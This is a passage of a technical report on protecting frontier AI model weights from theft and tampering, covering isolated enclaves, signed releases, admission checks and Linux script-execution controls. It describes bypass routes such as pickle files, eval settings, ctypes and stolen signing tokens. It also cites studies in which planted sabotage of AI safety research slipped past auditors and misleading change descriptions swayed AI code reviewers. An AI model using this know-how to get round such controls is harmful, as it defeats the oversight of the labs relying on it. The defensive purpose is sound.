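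RAND also allowed for free-form code. One option is a server where approved researchers can run anything, with a tight cap on output. Another is a computer or network cut off from all outside connections, in a room that no electronic storage may enter or leave. RAND would give at most 100 people access to the server and 50 to the room. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* also proposes isolated networks for the most flexible access to highly sensitive material.

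Thiergart and colleagues are stricter, banning interactive coding even in enclaves that are isolated and have an output cap. This may be because RAND's study dealt only with theft, whereas their draft also aims to protect models from tampering. Stealing the weights with code typed in such an enclave would be hard, but the code could still alter them.

A compromise may suit interpretability better than a complete ban. A laboratory could give interpretability researchers a separate enclave with its own copy of the weights, allow free-form code there, and never return that copy to training or service. Tampering could then corrupt the research but not the model that people use. The laboratory would have to guard another copy, and an attacker who got into the enclave would have far more freedom than in an ordinary one. This trade-off seems reasonable for a laboratory that relies on interpretability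 to check whether its models are safe. The draft leaves open whether the proposed checks on what AI chips run are feasible for interpretability, or even for ordinary training.

Another problem is that experiments on small models are useful only if the large model behaves the same way, and some faults and abilities appear only in very large runs. A laboratory can train a series of increasingly large models in the research environment and extrapolate from them, reserving the enclave for the largest. But the series has to stop below the threshold for covered models. Raising that threshold makes the extrapolation more reliable, but it also makes the models outside the enclave more valuable to steal.

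A frontier training run that fails overnight is a harder case, because thousands of expensive chips may sit idle while a fix goes through approval. RAND accepts this kind of loss at SL5. It would not let anyone connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to debug a critical production problem. Engineers can reduce the risk by getting good diagnostic tools approved before the run starts. They can't prepare for every fault, so the laboratory also needs to decide in advance who may approve an urgent fix and how quickly.

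### Small models that become dangerous

The boundary between the zones will also go out of date. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that the computing power language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. If that rate continued, a level of performance that takes a frontier-sized training run today would take an eighth of the computing power in two years and a sixty-fourth in four. A threshold based on size would soon let dangerous models into the looser zone.

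Thiergart and colleagues base their threshold on capability, which is more durable. But a laboratory can only measure a model's capabilities after at least partly training it. By then the weights may have spent weeks on machines that run unreviewed code, and moving them to an enclave won't recover a copy someone has already taken. Nevo suggests building small secure facilities that could, among other things, take in models whose importance became clear only after training. That would protect those models from then on. A more cautious laboratory would also test models at intervals during training, and would use an enclave from the start for any run it expected to come near the threshold.

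The output limit also protects smaller models less well. A cap that would delay the theft of several terabytes for years might delay the theft of a model one-hundredth the size by only a few weeks. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their cap works only if the weights are much larger than the data that legitimately has to leave, and that a laboratory would otherwise need different controls.

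### Algorithmic secrets in the looser zone

Moving the weights elsewhere leaves the research in the looser zone. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term "algorithmic insights" for the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper, such as a new training method or a better way of choosing data. These secrets exist in source code, documents, experimental systems and people's heads, so the looser zone contains many of them.

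Stolen weights are useful immediately, while a stolen training method is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it. But that person could use the method for several generations of models. Some of the most valuable ideas also take very few words to explain. Participants in the study's workshop thought an idea as important as the transformer, the design behind modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call.

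Controls on code can't prevent that, but they can close some of the other routes. A malicious package in a confined experiment may still be able to read the training code beside it, even if it can't reach the weights. An output limit designed for terabytes of weights would hardly slow the theft of a few thousand lines of text. In the draft, the main barrier is that nothing on the wider network connects to the internet. A laboratory that built the enclaves but left its research environment online would protect its weights much better than its methods.

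A laboratory may deliberately protect its weights more strongly than its insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define a separate five-level scale for insights, and accept that a laboratory might reasonably aim for level 4 on weights and level 2 on insights. But it should at least know it has made that choice. The statement "our research environment contains no frontier weights" is no evidence about the secrets the environment holds.

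Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, dividing the research so that each person sees only the part they need. At level 2 this is an informal habit of sharing sensitive work with the relevant team. Level 3 adds formal access lists, bans personal devices and restricts screenshots. At level 4, encryption separates the compartments and researchers can no longer use AI coding assistants hosted elsewhere. Level 5 bans remote work on the protected insights and prohibits anyone from working in more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

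For a confined experiment, the practical approach is to give each machine only the code and data its job needs. AI assistants make this harder. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an internal assistant with broad access to the code could reveal one team's secrets to another. An automated researcher would pose the same risk, since it is most useful when it can read everything.

### Expert disagreement and the case for preparing early

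Experts have disagreed about whether such measures are worthwhile. In RAND's 2024 interviews, some thought the SL3 measures were enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by the most capable states. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a number in the low tens, which others considered unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. RAND suggests resolving this by restricting the interface more and the number of people less. For example, giving a hundred researchers an interface that only accepts prompts may be less risky than letting ten open the files.

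The 2026 study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found a narrower disagreement. Experts on both sides generally accepted that strong security was needed and would be expensive, but they differed over whether the benefit justified the disruption in a particular organisation. More information about attackers would therefore settle only part of the argument, which also depends on how much the laboratory's models and methods are worth and how much research time it would lose.

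Thiergart and colleagues argue for preparing before anyone has settled this, because secure buildings take years to construct and chip makers have to include security features at the design stage. They want laboratories to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. Nevo, also an author of both RAND studies, makes a similar case. He thinks developing the tools doesn't in itself slow AI progress, but if only one company invests heavily in security, it may fall behind its competitors.

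The argument is convincing for buildings and chips, which researchers need not notice until the laboratory starts using them, but it is weaker for research code. If hundreds of experiments open the weight files directly, six months is probably too short to rewrite them all and teach everyone a new way of working. Starting that work now takes researchers' time, though parts of it take fairly little. A laboratory could start by requiring new experiments to reach frontier models through an internal service instead of opening the files. This would leave fewer experiments to move later, and it needs no new building.

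Anthropic's 2025 account of its own protections makes a simpler division, separating controls for employee devices from those for the environments that hold weights. The draft goes much further and divides the research work itself. To learn how much the enclave rules would disrupt work, a laboratory could try them on one fine-tuning team for a month, with the old system as a fallback. It could record how long each approval took and how often someone needed an interactive prompt to find out what had gone wrong.

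## Packaging, reviewing and signing Python programs that read weights

After most experiments move out of the enclave, a smaller group of Python programs still has to read frontier weights, such as those that fine-tune a model or record its internal signals. The laboratory must approve each one before it runs, so it first has to decide what counts as one program. That could be a single script, a package with all its modules, or a container image, a file that holds a complete software environment, including the interpreter and system libraries.

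### Scripts, packages and container images

The script is the part of the program that researchers change most often, but it is usually a small part. A 40-line fine-tuning script might import several hundred modules, and a signature on the script proves only that nobody has altered those 40 lines.

Python looks for modules in a list of folders, normally starting with the one that contains the script. If that folder holds a file with the same name as a library module, Python may load the file instead of the library. Environment variables can add more folders to the list. If a settings file names a Python class, editing that file can also change which code runs. None of these changes invalidates the script's signature.

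Signing each module separately shows that someone approved each file, but not which versions belong together. An attacker could combine today's script with last year's signed version of a module, which may have a flaw that engineers have since fixed.

The build system solves this by packaging the script, its modules and its Python libraries into one signed release, with a list of every file's hash. The launcher also has to start Python in isolated mode, so that it ignores its environment variables, the script's own folder and the user's personal library folder. Otherwise Python could still load a module from outside the package.

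A container image also fixes the versions of the interpreter and the system libraries. But it often contains a shell, and the person who submits a job can usually choose a different start command or attach outside folders. If a laboratory signs one general PyTorch image and lets researchers attach their home folders, it has recreated the interpreter gap, because the approved image can run unapproved code from those folders.

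| Unit of approval | What the signature covers | What can still change the program's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Single script | One text file | Imported modules, libraries, the interpreter, arguments, settings and data |
| Packaged program | The script, its modules and its Python libraries | The interpreter, system libraries, arguments, settings and data |
| Container image | The whole software environment above the operating system's kernel | The start command, attached folders, arguments, settings and data |

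The safest way to run a program that reads weights is probably to package it and put it in a small container image with a fixed start command. The image should have no shell or package installer, and the cluster should refuse to attach folders that contain code. The drawback is that engineers can't open a shell inside the container when something goes wrong.

### From a reviewed commit to a running job

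Much of the vocabulary for approving a release comes from SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification for preventing tampering with a program on its way from source code to users. It has separate levels for source code and for the build.

A researcher first submits a commit, a recorded change to the source code, and someone else reviews it. In SLSA's *Source*, level 1 requires version control and level 2 requires a reliable history of who changed what. Level 3 requires the system to enforce the organisation's own rules automatically, and level 4 requires two trusted people, one of whom can be the author, to agree to every change. They must approve the final version, so edits made during the review need review too. Approval applies only to a specific place, such as one branch of the code, so a fine-tuning method approved for the research branch would need a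 new approval for the enclave branch.

Next, a build system that the researcher can't alter fetches the approved commit and assembles the package. It should install only library versions whose hashes are on a fixed list. It also produces provenance, a record of the source code and build process behind the package. At level 1 of SLSA's Build track, the record is easy to forge. At level 2, a hosted build platform generates and signs it. Level 3 also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key away from the build steps. An enclave should require level 3, since a malicious package's build script could otherwise steal the key and sign anything.

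Other steps, such as testing or scanning for known flaws, can add their own signatures. Lees and Chuvakin (2025) point out in *How Google Does It* that a release still has to meet the other requirements even if an attacker compromises the scanner.

The last step is the admission check, in which the cluster verifies the signatures before it starts the job. By default, Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers, will run an image without verifying who built it or whether anyone reviewed it, according to the payments company Block, which added its own check.

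A laboratory can strengthen the check by requiring jobs to pass it before they can read the weights. The cluster would give only jobs that pass the credential that opens the weight files, so a job that started without approval could run but could not read them.

These steps still depend on the people who carry them out and the accounts they use. In the October 2026 attack on LiteLLM, attackers needed only stolen tokens to get a malicious release approved and signed. Requiring reviewers to approve with a physical security key would make such an attack harder.

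### Google's Binary Authorization for Borg

The best-documented example of this process is at Google, which runs its services on a system called Borg. In a white paper, Google (2019) presented the admission check, Binary Authorization for Borg, as a protection against insiders and against outsiders with stolen staff credentials. The check is meant to stop any employee, acting alone, from running code that reads user data. A laboratory could use the same design to protect model weights.

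According to Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, every service has its own identity and a policy for which code may run under it. By default, the code must be traceable to readable source and come from a specified location in the company's repository, which generally means that someone has reviewed it. Command-line options and other settings go through the same review. Borg checks each submitted job against the policy, even if the person submitting it is otherwise authorised to run it, before issuing the certificate that the job needs to identify itself to other services.

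Google can also monitor jobs without blocking them. A process checks running jobs at least once a day and notifies the service's owners if one no longer meets its policy. In rare cases a service can opt out of blocking and keep only the monitoring. Lees and Chuvakin recall that Google first ran policies in dry-run mode to see what enforcement would have stopped. This revealed problems such as outdated software without disrupting anyone, but the operations team spent more time fixing violations than preventing them. New projects now usually begin enforcement after only a brief trial.

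A laboratory with hundreds of existing experiments would probably need a longer trial than that, but it should set an end date in advance because dry-run mode blocks nothing.

In an emergency, a Google developer can override the check with a special flag and a written justification. The system records the details with a snapshot of the code and alerts the central security team and the service's owners. Google's commercial version has a similar override. According to Google Cloud's *Use breakglass (GKE, Distributed Cloud)*, adding a label to the job's specification triggers the override and leaves an entry in the audit log.

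An alert after the job starts may be enough when the main concern is a service outage. It protects weights less well, because a laboratory can't take back a stolen copy. For an enclave, a second person should approve the override before the job starts, and the output limit should stay in force.

Google admits two limits that matter for AI laboratories. It often reviews outside developers' changes to open-source code less closely than its own, and open-source code makes up most of a Python research program. It also says that iterative development of machine learning code doesn't suit human review before deployment, and that it uses "alternative controls" there, which it doesn't describe. The system is therefore good evidence that a very large company can enforce approval for ordinary services, but it gives little guidance on experimental code.

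Google also had an easier starting point than most laboratories, because most of its teams already shared one code repository, build system and review process. A laboratory where each team launches jobs in its own way would have to standardise that first.

### What still gets in after signing

A signed program still reads arguments, settings and data each time it runs, and any of these can change what it does. If a fine-tuning program accepts a checkpoint location as an argument, a user could point it at a pickle file that contains code. If it also accepts an output location, a user could send results to a folder that nobody monitors.

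A more direct problem is that Python can evaluate a string as code. Some research programs use this to let people type a formula for the learning rate or a rule for selecting training examples. A field that accepts any Python expression effectively gives the user a Python prompt, even if the program itself has passed review.

Data can contain code too. Some datasets come with a loading script, and chat templates, which arrange a conversation into the text a model reads, are written in a small programming language. Engineers can convert the datasets to a plain format before bringing them into the enclave, and include the templates in the signed package.

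Google's rule of reviewing settings like code closes most of these routes, but a researcher who wants to try five learning rates would need approval for all five values. A laboratory could instead review the range of allowed settings once and let researchers choose freely within it. For an assumed fine-tuning program, the settings might be:

- a learning rate between 0 and 0.01
- a whole number of training steps, up to 50,000
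- a learning-rate schedule from a fixed list, such as constant or linear
- a dataset from an internal register, which stores the hash of each approved version

The program would reject any field that isn't on this list and any value of the wrong type, and it would choose the output location itself. Typed settings also help researchers, because a mistyped learning rate stops the job at once instead of wasting a night of computing time. If someone needs a schedule that isn't on the list, an engineer adds it to the program and the new version goes through review.

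An automated check during the build can search the laboratory's own code for functions that run text as code, import a module by name or load pickle files. This will find most uses that nobody has tried to hide, but an author could probably hide one deliberately. The check is less useful for large libraries such as PyTorch, which use these functions legitimately.

Even well-chosen options could leak the weights gradually over many runs, so the program should log every value it receives and limit how often a user can run it.

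### How many reviewers this takes

In the same assumed laboratory, 300 researchers make a total of 6,000 changed runs a day. If a reviewer needs 10 minutes for each run, review would take 1,000 hours a day. At eight hours each, the laboratory would need 125 full-time reviewers, more than two for every five researchers.

If only 5% of the runs touch frontier weights, the work falls to 50 hours a day. Six reviewers could almost cover this, but they provide only 48 hours, so a backlog would slowly build up. A laboratory that wanted quick answers would need spare capacity, perhaps eight reviewers. The table shows how the total changes with other assumptions.

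| Assumption | Reviews a day | Minutes per review | Hours a day | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review every changed run | 6,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 125 |
| Review the 5% that touch frontier weights | 300 | 10 | 50 | About 6 |
| As above, but half change only typed settings | 150 | 10 | 25 | About 3 |
| 5%, with a more careful review | 300 | 30 | 150 | About 19 |
| 5%, with eight times as many runs | 2,400 | 10 | 400 | 50 |

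The effort depends most on the share of runs that touch the weights, so separating the environments saves more than speeding up the reviews. Ten minutes may also be optimistic. It could be enough for a small change to a familiar program, but hardly enough to understand a new one.

### Automatic signing

A laboratory could avoid most of this work by letting the build system sign everything that passes automated checks. Shopify built a service called Voucher that does this. Every build pipeline sends Voucher the location of a new image, which it then checks and signs. One of the checks verifies only that the image came from a Shopify-owned repository.

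A signature of that kind records where the code came from. It keeps out code that someone built on a laptop or downloaded from elsewhere, and it lets investigators find the exact source after an incident. It also adds very little delay. But nobody has judged what the code does, so a researcher who commits code that copies the weights would get a valid signature within minutes. SLSA's specification states that its levels don't show whether developers followed secure coding practices, and that a program's level doesn't depend on the level of the libraries it uses.

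Automatic signing is therefore a poor basis for admitting code to an enclave, but quite a good one for the research environment. Google allows something similar for services without access to sensitive data, where policies may require only that the code is traceable. It keeps the source for at least 18 months, even if nobody has submitted the code to the main repository. A laboratory with the same retention rule could let researchers run unreviewed experiments at nearly full speed and still find out later what ran.

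### AI-written code and AI reviewers

The volume of code is growing quickly because AI now writes most of it at the leading laboratories. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* earlier estimated that AI wrote around 50% of Anthropic's new code. By May 2026 the share was more than 80%, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The news site TechSpot reports that Google's share rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% in late 2025 and 75% in 2026.

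Individual engineers can now produce changes faster than a colleague can read them. Fortune (2026) quotes Boris Cherny, an engineer at Anthropic, who submitted 22 changes in one day and 27 the day before, all written by the company's model Claude. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic cautions that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity, but a reviewer still has to read those lines. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't keep up.

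AI can also weaken a two-person rule without breaking it. SLSA defines a trusted person as a human, so an AI reviewer doesn't count towards the two. But if an engineer submits AI-written code they have barely read and a colleague approves it, the change meets the rule even though only one person has read it properly.

AI can help with reviewing too. In 2025, Anthropic used Claude to help review routine changes, mainly to less sensitive files, and required additional human reviews for some changes to repositories with model weights or security infrastructure. By 2026, an automated Claude reviewer checked every proposed change to the company's codebase. Anthropic estimated that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, which is useful for a check that takes almost no human time. But those bugs were accidental, and the reviewer may catch a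 smaller share of planted flaws because an attacker will try to make them look ordinary.

*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well auditors find deliberate flaws. An expert researcher carried out ten new AI safety experiments honestly, then produced 12 sabotaged versions that led to wrong conclusions. The 25 human auditors had 90 minutes for each project, worked with AI assistance and could run their own experiments, but they fully identified a planted flaw in only 17% of cases. Claude Fable 5.1 did so in 32% of cases without running any experiments. It probably did better than the humans overall, although the sample was too small to be sure.

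The auditors also had trouble telling honest work from sabotage. At one threshold, they flagged 51% of the sabotaged projects and 31% of the honest ones. If the same false-alarm rate applied to the 300 daily reviews in the example above, reviewers would have to investigate about 93 honest changes a day.

These results may be too pessimistic about detecting weight theft. One person created all the sabotage, and some of it was poor experimental design, which is harder to recognise than code that copies a file. The results apply more directly to tampering, where a small change to the training data or a test could damage a model without looking like an attack.

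False alarms are a problem for AI reviewers as well. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on files with known security flaws and on repaired versions of the same files. With a neutral prompt, Claude Opus 4.5 flagged 95.7% of the flawed files but cleared only 12.0% of the repaired ones. Some of the flags on repaired files may have been for other, real flaws. Newer models may well be better at telling flawed files from repaired ones, but a high detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate. The study also found that a misleading description of a change could lead an AI reviewer to approve it, and that hiding the description restored detection in every affected case.

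An AI reviewer should therefore check every change, with the author's description hidden, but a person should still approve any program that reads the weights. Shenoy and colleagues found that humans and AI models caught different flaws, so using both is better than using either alone. The human reviewer can save time by focusing on which files the program opens, where it writes its results, and whether any setting lets a user add code. These questions are easier to answer in 10 minutes than whether the research is sound, and typed settings and a fixed output location make them easier still.

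## Making Python on Linux refuse unapproved scripts

A signed release records which scripts a laboratory has approved, but Python on Linux will still run any other script. An attacker who gets into a machine that reads weights could leave the signed fine-tuning program unchanged and run their own script with the same interpreter. A small container image without a shell makes this harder, but the image still contains Python.

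Python could check each script with the kernel and refuse to run any that the policy doesn't allow. The kernel has supported this check since Linux 6.14, released in 2025. Standard Python doesn't appear to use it, so a laboratory that wants this protection has to build its own version of Python. That is realistic for a few programs near the weights but much less so for a whole research cluster.

### How the check works

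Suppose someone starts Python with a script called train.py. A cooperating interpreter opens the file as usual but, before running it, passes the open file to the kernel in an execveat call with the AT_EXECVE_CHECK flag. The kernel applies its policy as if the user had run the file directly, but doesn't execute it. The call returns zero if the policy allows the file to run and an error if it doesn't. According to *Executability check* in the Linux kernel documentation, the purpose is to give direct and indirect execution the same result.

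Linux already had a way to test whether a user may execute a file, but it checks only the file's permissions and the settings of the disk the file is on. The new check also applies the rules of security modules such as IPE, as Salaün (2024) explains in *exec*, the patch that added the flag. An interpreter can't make an ordinary execveat call instead, because the kernel would then start the file and might choose a different interpreter.

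The interpreter should pass an open file rather than a path. If Python passed a path, an attacker could keep an approved script there during the check and swap in another before Python opened it. An open file still refers to the same file even if someone reuses its name. The call accepts both forms, so anyone reviewing an interpreter should look at which one it uses.

An attacker might still rewrite the file between the check and the moment Python reads it. Salaün (2025), in *Add O_DENY_WRITE (complement AT_EXECVE_CHECK)*, proposed letting interpreters block writes to a script while they use it. Christian Brauner, who maintains the kernel's file system code, rejected this because it could break other programs and he thought the problem should be solved in the interpreters themselves. Aleksa Sarai of SUSE pointed out that people who need this protection would probably use fs-verity or dm-verity,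 kernel features that verify stored files and make them read-only. These features suit a weight enclave, where a signed release does not need to change while it is running.

What the check blocks depends on the machine's policy. Without further policy, a script passes if it has execute permission and isn't on a disk mounted with the "noexec" option, which forbids execution. Researchers can give their own scripts execute permission, so the check would prevent some accidents but hardly any attacks. A stricter policy would use noexec for every folder that researchers can write to. It could also use the kernel's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), which compares a file with a signed hash, or IPE, which can require files to come from verified storage. IPE could apply its rules only to the interpreter until Huang (2025), in *ipe*, added support for the new check.

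### Two settings and where they fit

Many everyday scripts have no execute permission, and some users need to run scripts that nobody has approved. If every interpreter enforced the check everywhere, a lot of machines would stop working. The kernel therefore provides two settings that an administrator can turn on for some processes and not others.

Under SECBIT_EXEC_RESTRICT_FILE, the file restriction, an interpreter should refuse any script file that fails the check. Under SECBIT_EXEC_DENY_INTERACTIVE, the command ban, it should refuse typed commands and code passed as an argument, but it can still accept code from standard input if the code comes from a file that passes the check. It should refuse text piped in from another program because there is no file to check.

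A process passes both settings on to the processes it starts, and it can lock them so that nobody can turn them off. But the kernel only stores the settings, and the interpreter has to enforce them. In *security*, the patch that introduced the settings, Salaün (2024) warns that they make sense only if the process and all its parents are trusted. An untrusted parent could run its own malicious code or hide the settings from the interpreter. The service manager or container software should therefore set them, because a researcher's job script could leave them out.

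The kernel documentation describes a purpose for each of the four combinations:

- With both settings off, everything runs, but the interpreter should still make the check so that administrators can log the results.
- The file restriction alone is for user sessions, where it protects trusted people from running a harmful script by mistake.
- The command ban alone is for services whose scripts are already verified in some other way but don't yet have the right permissions.
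- Both settings together are for system services that should run only trusted scripts, even if an untrusted user starts them.

The table applies these to four common roles on a research cluster, assuming that the interpreters cooperate.

| File restriction / command ban | Weight-serving process | Batch job | Login session | Notebook server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off / off | For logging before enforcement | Suits unreviewed experiments | Suits an ordinary research login | Files and cells run freely |
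| On / off | Leaves typed code open for no benefit | Leaves code passed as an argument open | Best fit, but users can paste in a script's text | Checks imported files but not cells |
| Off / on | Temporary, with scripts on verified storage | Temporary, with scripts on verified storage | Makes the shell unusable | Blocks every cell or has no effect on them |
| On / on | Best fit | Best fit for signed releases | Makes the shell unusable | Blocks every cell or has no effect on them |

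Both settings are easiest to turn on for a process that serves a model to users. Its code changes perhaps once a week and nobody needs to type commands into it, so the settings take almost no time away from research. The same is true of a batch job that runs a signed release. A batch job that runs a new experiment needs the file restriction off, which is one reason to keep such jobs away from the weights.

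Login sessions are harder to handle because, under the command ban, a cooperating shell would refuse everything the user typed. A laboratory could combine an ordinary shell with a cooperating Python, which would let engineers type shell commands but not Python ones. But the ordinary shell would still run unapproved shell scripts, so it is better to allow no routine logins on a machine that reads weights.

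None of the combinations suits a notebook server. The server's own files can all be approved, but researchers send it new code over the network and expect it to run. The ban would make the notebook software useless if it treated each cell as an interactive command, but if only Python's own prompt obeyed the ban, every cell would still run. Where to allow notebooks therefore depends on which machines they can reach, and these settings don't control that.

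### From CLIP OS to Linux 6.14

The idea came from CLIP OS, a hardened version of Linux from France's national cybersecurity agency. Its developers added a flag called O_MAYEXEC for interpreters to set when opening a file they might run. They modified Bash, Java, Perl and Python to use the flag and blocked Python's interactive mode, as Salaün recounts in *Script execution control (was O_MAYEXEC)*. CLIP OS used this approach for more than a decade, which is good evidence that it can work on a system whose builders control every interpreter.

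Getting it into standard Linux took much longer. Salaün sent the first version to the kernel's developers on 12 December 2018 and version 23 on 12 December 2024. In between, he tried a flag on another system call, a new system call and a new mode for the existing permission test, according to his conference slides, *Closing the script execution control gap* (2024). The final design separates the check from its enforcement, so an administrator can log what an interpreter would refuse before turning enforcement on. Kernel maintainers accepted it for Linux 6.14, as the kernel's *Merge tag 'AT_EXECVE_CHECK-v6.14-rc1'* records.

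Google's ChromeOS uses a simpler method. It controls shell scripts in a similar way, and its version of the standard C library refuses to preload a library from a disk mounted with the noexec option. This works because Google controls the whole system. But the C library checks only the mount option, not file permissions or security modules, and the kernel's audit log doesn't record the check. Salaün thought this method would not work on general-purpose Linux distributions.

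### Which interpreters make the check

CPython, the standard version of Python, is the most important gap. In a discussion on Python's developer forum, *Adding support for Linux IMA (Integrity Measurement Architecture) and Linux executability secure bits*, a contributor offered to add the check after Linux 6.14 came out. Another participant replied that this was probably not "on the table" for the standard version, because users would expect it to be complete and secure and the project didn't have the staff to promise that. They suggested building a custom interpreter with Python's existing hooks.

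Shells are in a similar position. The same contributor could find only an open request for Perl and nothing for Bash. However, openEuler, a Chinese version of Linux, has a Bash patch, *only scripts verified by execveat are allowed to run* (wangyuhang, 2024), which checks the script file that Bash opens when it starts. An administrator turns it on with a boot option for the whole machine, so the two process settings don't affect it. It doesn't check typed commands, and it doesn't appear to check files that a script loads later. openEuler's *Script execution control* also adds the kernel's part of the check to an older kernel.

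The 2026 kernel documentation still includes its warning about existing interpreters, so a claim that a cluster "runs Linux 6.14 or later with both settings on" is not evidence that Python refuses any scripts. A laboratory can test its own interpreter in a few minutes by turning on the file restriction and running a harmless script without execute permission. If the script runs, the interpreter isn't enforcing the restriction.

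### What a custom Python can enforce

Python has two kinds of hook that a laboratory can use to add the check. Dower (2018) describes them in *PEP 578*, one of the numbered proposals that Python's developers use to agree on changes.

One hook controls io.open_code, the function Python uses to open the main script and every imported module. By default the function just opens the file, but a custom build can attach a handler, written in C, before Python starts. The handler could run the kernel check, read the file into memory and return that copy to Python, or raise an error if the file fails. It could also compare the copy with the hashes in the signed release, so that later changes to the file on disk would not affect what runs. Python accepts only one such handler and has no function for replacing it from a script.

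The other kind is the audit hooks that a laboratory can use to log dynamic code for its inventory. These hooks also run when Python loads a compiled library. Besides logging, a hook can raise an error to stop the operation that triggered it, or end the whole program.

In a 2019 conference talk, *Auditing Hooks and Security Transparency for Python*, Dower and Christian Heimes said a locked-down build should handle code that doesn't come from files, refuse code on the command line or from other programs, and ignore Python's environment variables. They also recommended good access controls on temporary and home folders. A build like this behaves as if both kernel settings were always on. According to the kernel documentation, this is acceptable for a sealed container image, whose builders can make sure that every legitimate file passes.

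Refusing all text that a program compiles in memory would be much harder, because Python also compiles text when it imports a module from source, and parts of its standard library do the same. For example, the dataclasses module writes small functions as text and executes them. A hook could allow this only for modules in the signed release, but an attacker might pass their own text through one of those modules. For most programs, it is probably better to block unapproved files and command-line code, log the rest, and investigate anything unusual.

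The hooks should add little running time. Dower found that adding the hook points changed most benchmarks by no more than 5% in either direction when no hooks were attached. Attached hooks take extra time, but a training program does most of its importing and compiling at the start, so a run that lasts for days would hardly be affected. Maintenance is a larger burden. Every Python security update requires a new build and another round of tests, and a laboratory that falls behind may leave known flaws unpatched.

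One such flaw affected the hooks themselves. In March 2026, *SourcelessFileLoader does not use io.open_code()* (Larson, 2026) announced that Python had not been calling that function when it loaded an old type of bytecode file that has no source file beside it. A handler that refused every unapproved script would still have let these files through. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-2297* (2026) lists Python 3.10 versions before 3.10.21 and 3.11 versions before 3.11.16 as affected. Besides updating Python, an organization could have its build system reject any release that contains bytecode without its source.

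Python's developers warn against treating the hooks as a sandbox. According to Dower, the many attempts to build a sandbox inside CPython have all failed because Python itself needs the functions that an attacker would misuse. A 2022 addition to Python's manual, *gh-87604*, states that malicious code can "trivially disable or bypass" hooks that a program adds from Python. It says that security hooks need to be in place before Python starts, and that administrators should also remove modules that can change arbitrary memory, such as ctypes.

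That last condition is a serious problem for machine learning. PyTorch uses ctypes, and much of its work happens in compiled libraries that can write anywhere in the program's memory. A laboratory can't remove all of these and still train a model. The hooks therefore help keep unapproved code from starting, but they offer little protection once malicious code is running in the same process.

### Checking files from outside with fapolicyd

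Laboratories that don't want to maintain their own Python can use fapolicyd (File Access Policy Daemon), a Linux service that works with an unmodified interpreter because it controls which files programs can open. Oracle's *About the File Access Policy Daemon* explains that the kernel notifies fapolicyd when a program tries to open or execute a file, and fapolicyd then checks the file against a database of trusted files and a set of rules. If the rules deny access, Python can't read the script and so can't run it.

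The fapolicyd service uses a file's type to distinguish code from data. The rule list in Oracle's *Managing Policies* has a group for programming languages that includes Python source and bytecode. An administrator can therefore block untrusted Python files without approving every dataset. But if the service misidentifies a script as plain text, the rule for Python files won't apply.

fapolicyd is easiest to run on a machine whose software comes from the operating system's package manager. Red Hat's *Blocking and allowing applications by using fapolicyd* explains that the service uses the package database as its list of trusted programs and scripts, and updates the list when packages change. A laboratory could distribute its weight-serving program as one of these packages and have little extra work.

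Research machines are much more trouble. According to Oracle's *About the Trust Database*, an administrator has to manually add files installed with pip, Python's usual installer, or compiled on the machine. If a researcher changes a script 20 times a day, an administrator would have to approve it 20 times or trust the whole folder. Trusting the folder would let anyone who can write to it run whatever they like.

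fapolicyd can block even packaged files. In a Red Hat forum post, *fapolicyd trust rpmdb does not include some installed files*, a user found that the service had denied access to a packaged start-up file for the Emacs text editor.

For a weight-serving machine, fapolicyd is probably the quickest improvement, and it also applies to Perl, shell scripts and any other interpreter left on the machine. A custom Python can follow later to refuse code that was never in a file, which fapolicyd doesn't cover.

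### Code that gets past these checks

| Code | Cooperating interpreter, both settings on | Custom Python with hooks | fapolicyd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unapproved script or module | Blocks it, if the interpreter also checks imports | Blocks it | Blocks it, if it recognises the file type |
| Typed command or code passed as an argument | Blocks it | Can block it | No effect |
| Text that an approved program evaluates | No effect | Can log or block it | No effect |
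| Instructions in a pickle file | No effect | Can log or block them | No effect if it treats the file as data |
| Calls from Python into compiled code | No effect | Can log some of them | Checks the library file but not the call |

The most common gap is text that an approved program evaluates in memory, because the program opens no new file for the kernel to check. Engineers have to close this gap in the program itself, for example with typed settings.

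Calls into compiled code are harder to control. A Python script can use ctypes to call functions in any library the machine allows, including functions that put new machine code in memory, where IPE can't verify it. A separate kernel policy can stop a program from running code in memory it has written to, and Salaün recommends one for this reason. But some research software compiles code as it runs and would stop working under such a policy.

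An approved script can also run unapproved code that it receives as input. Salaün's slides list this as a drawback and give "eval" functions on untrusted input as the example. Python's standard library contains several modules that run text or files passed to them, and approving the whole library approves these too. For a program that reads weights, the build system should leave out every module the program doesn't need. This takes some testing, because programs often import modules indirectly.

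According to the Linux kernel documentation, IPE does not protect against malicious developers who are authorised to sign code. Sarai noted that an attacker with full administrator powers has plenty of ways to run code without an interpreter. A laboratory worried about either threat needs two-person review and limits on what can leave the machine, even if Python refuses every unapproved script.

### Logging before enforcing

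A rollout can start with a Python build that makes the check, records the result and runs the script anyway. The kernel documentation recommends making the check even when the interpreter ignores the result, partly so that administrators can prepare for enforcement. Teams that use fapolicyd can run a similar trial with its permissive option, which ManKier's *fapolicyd* lists.

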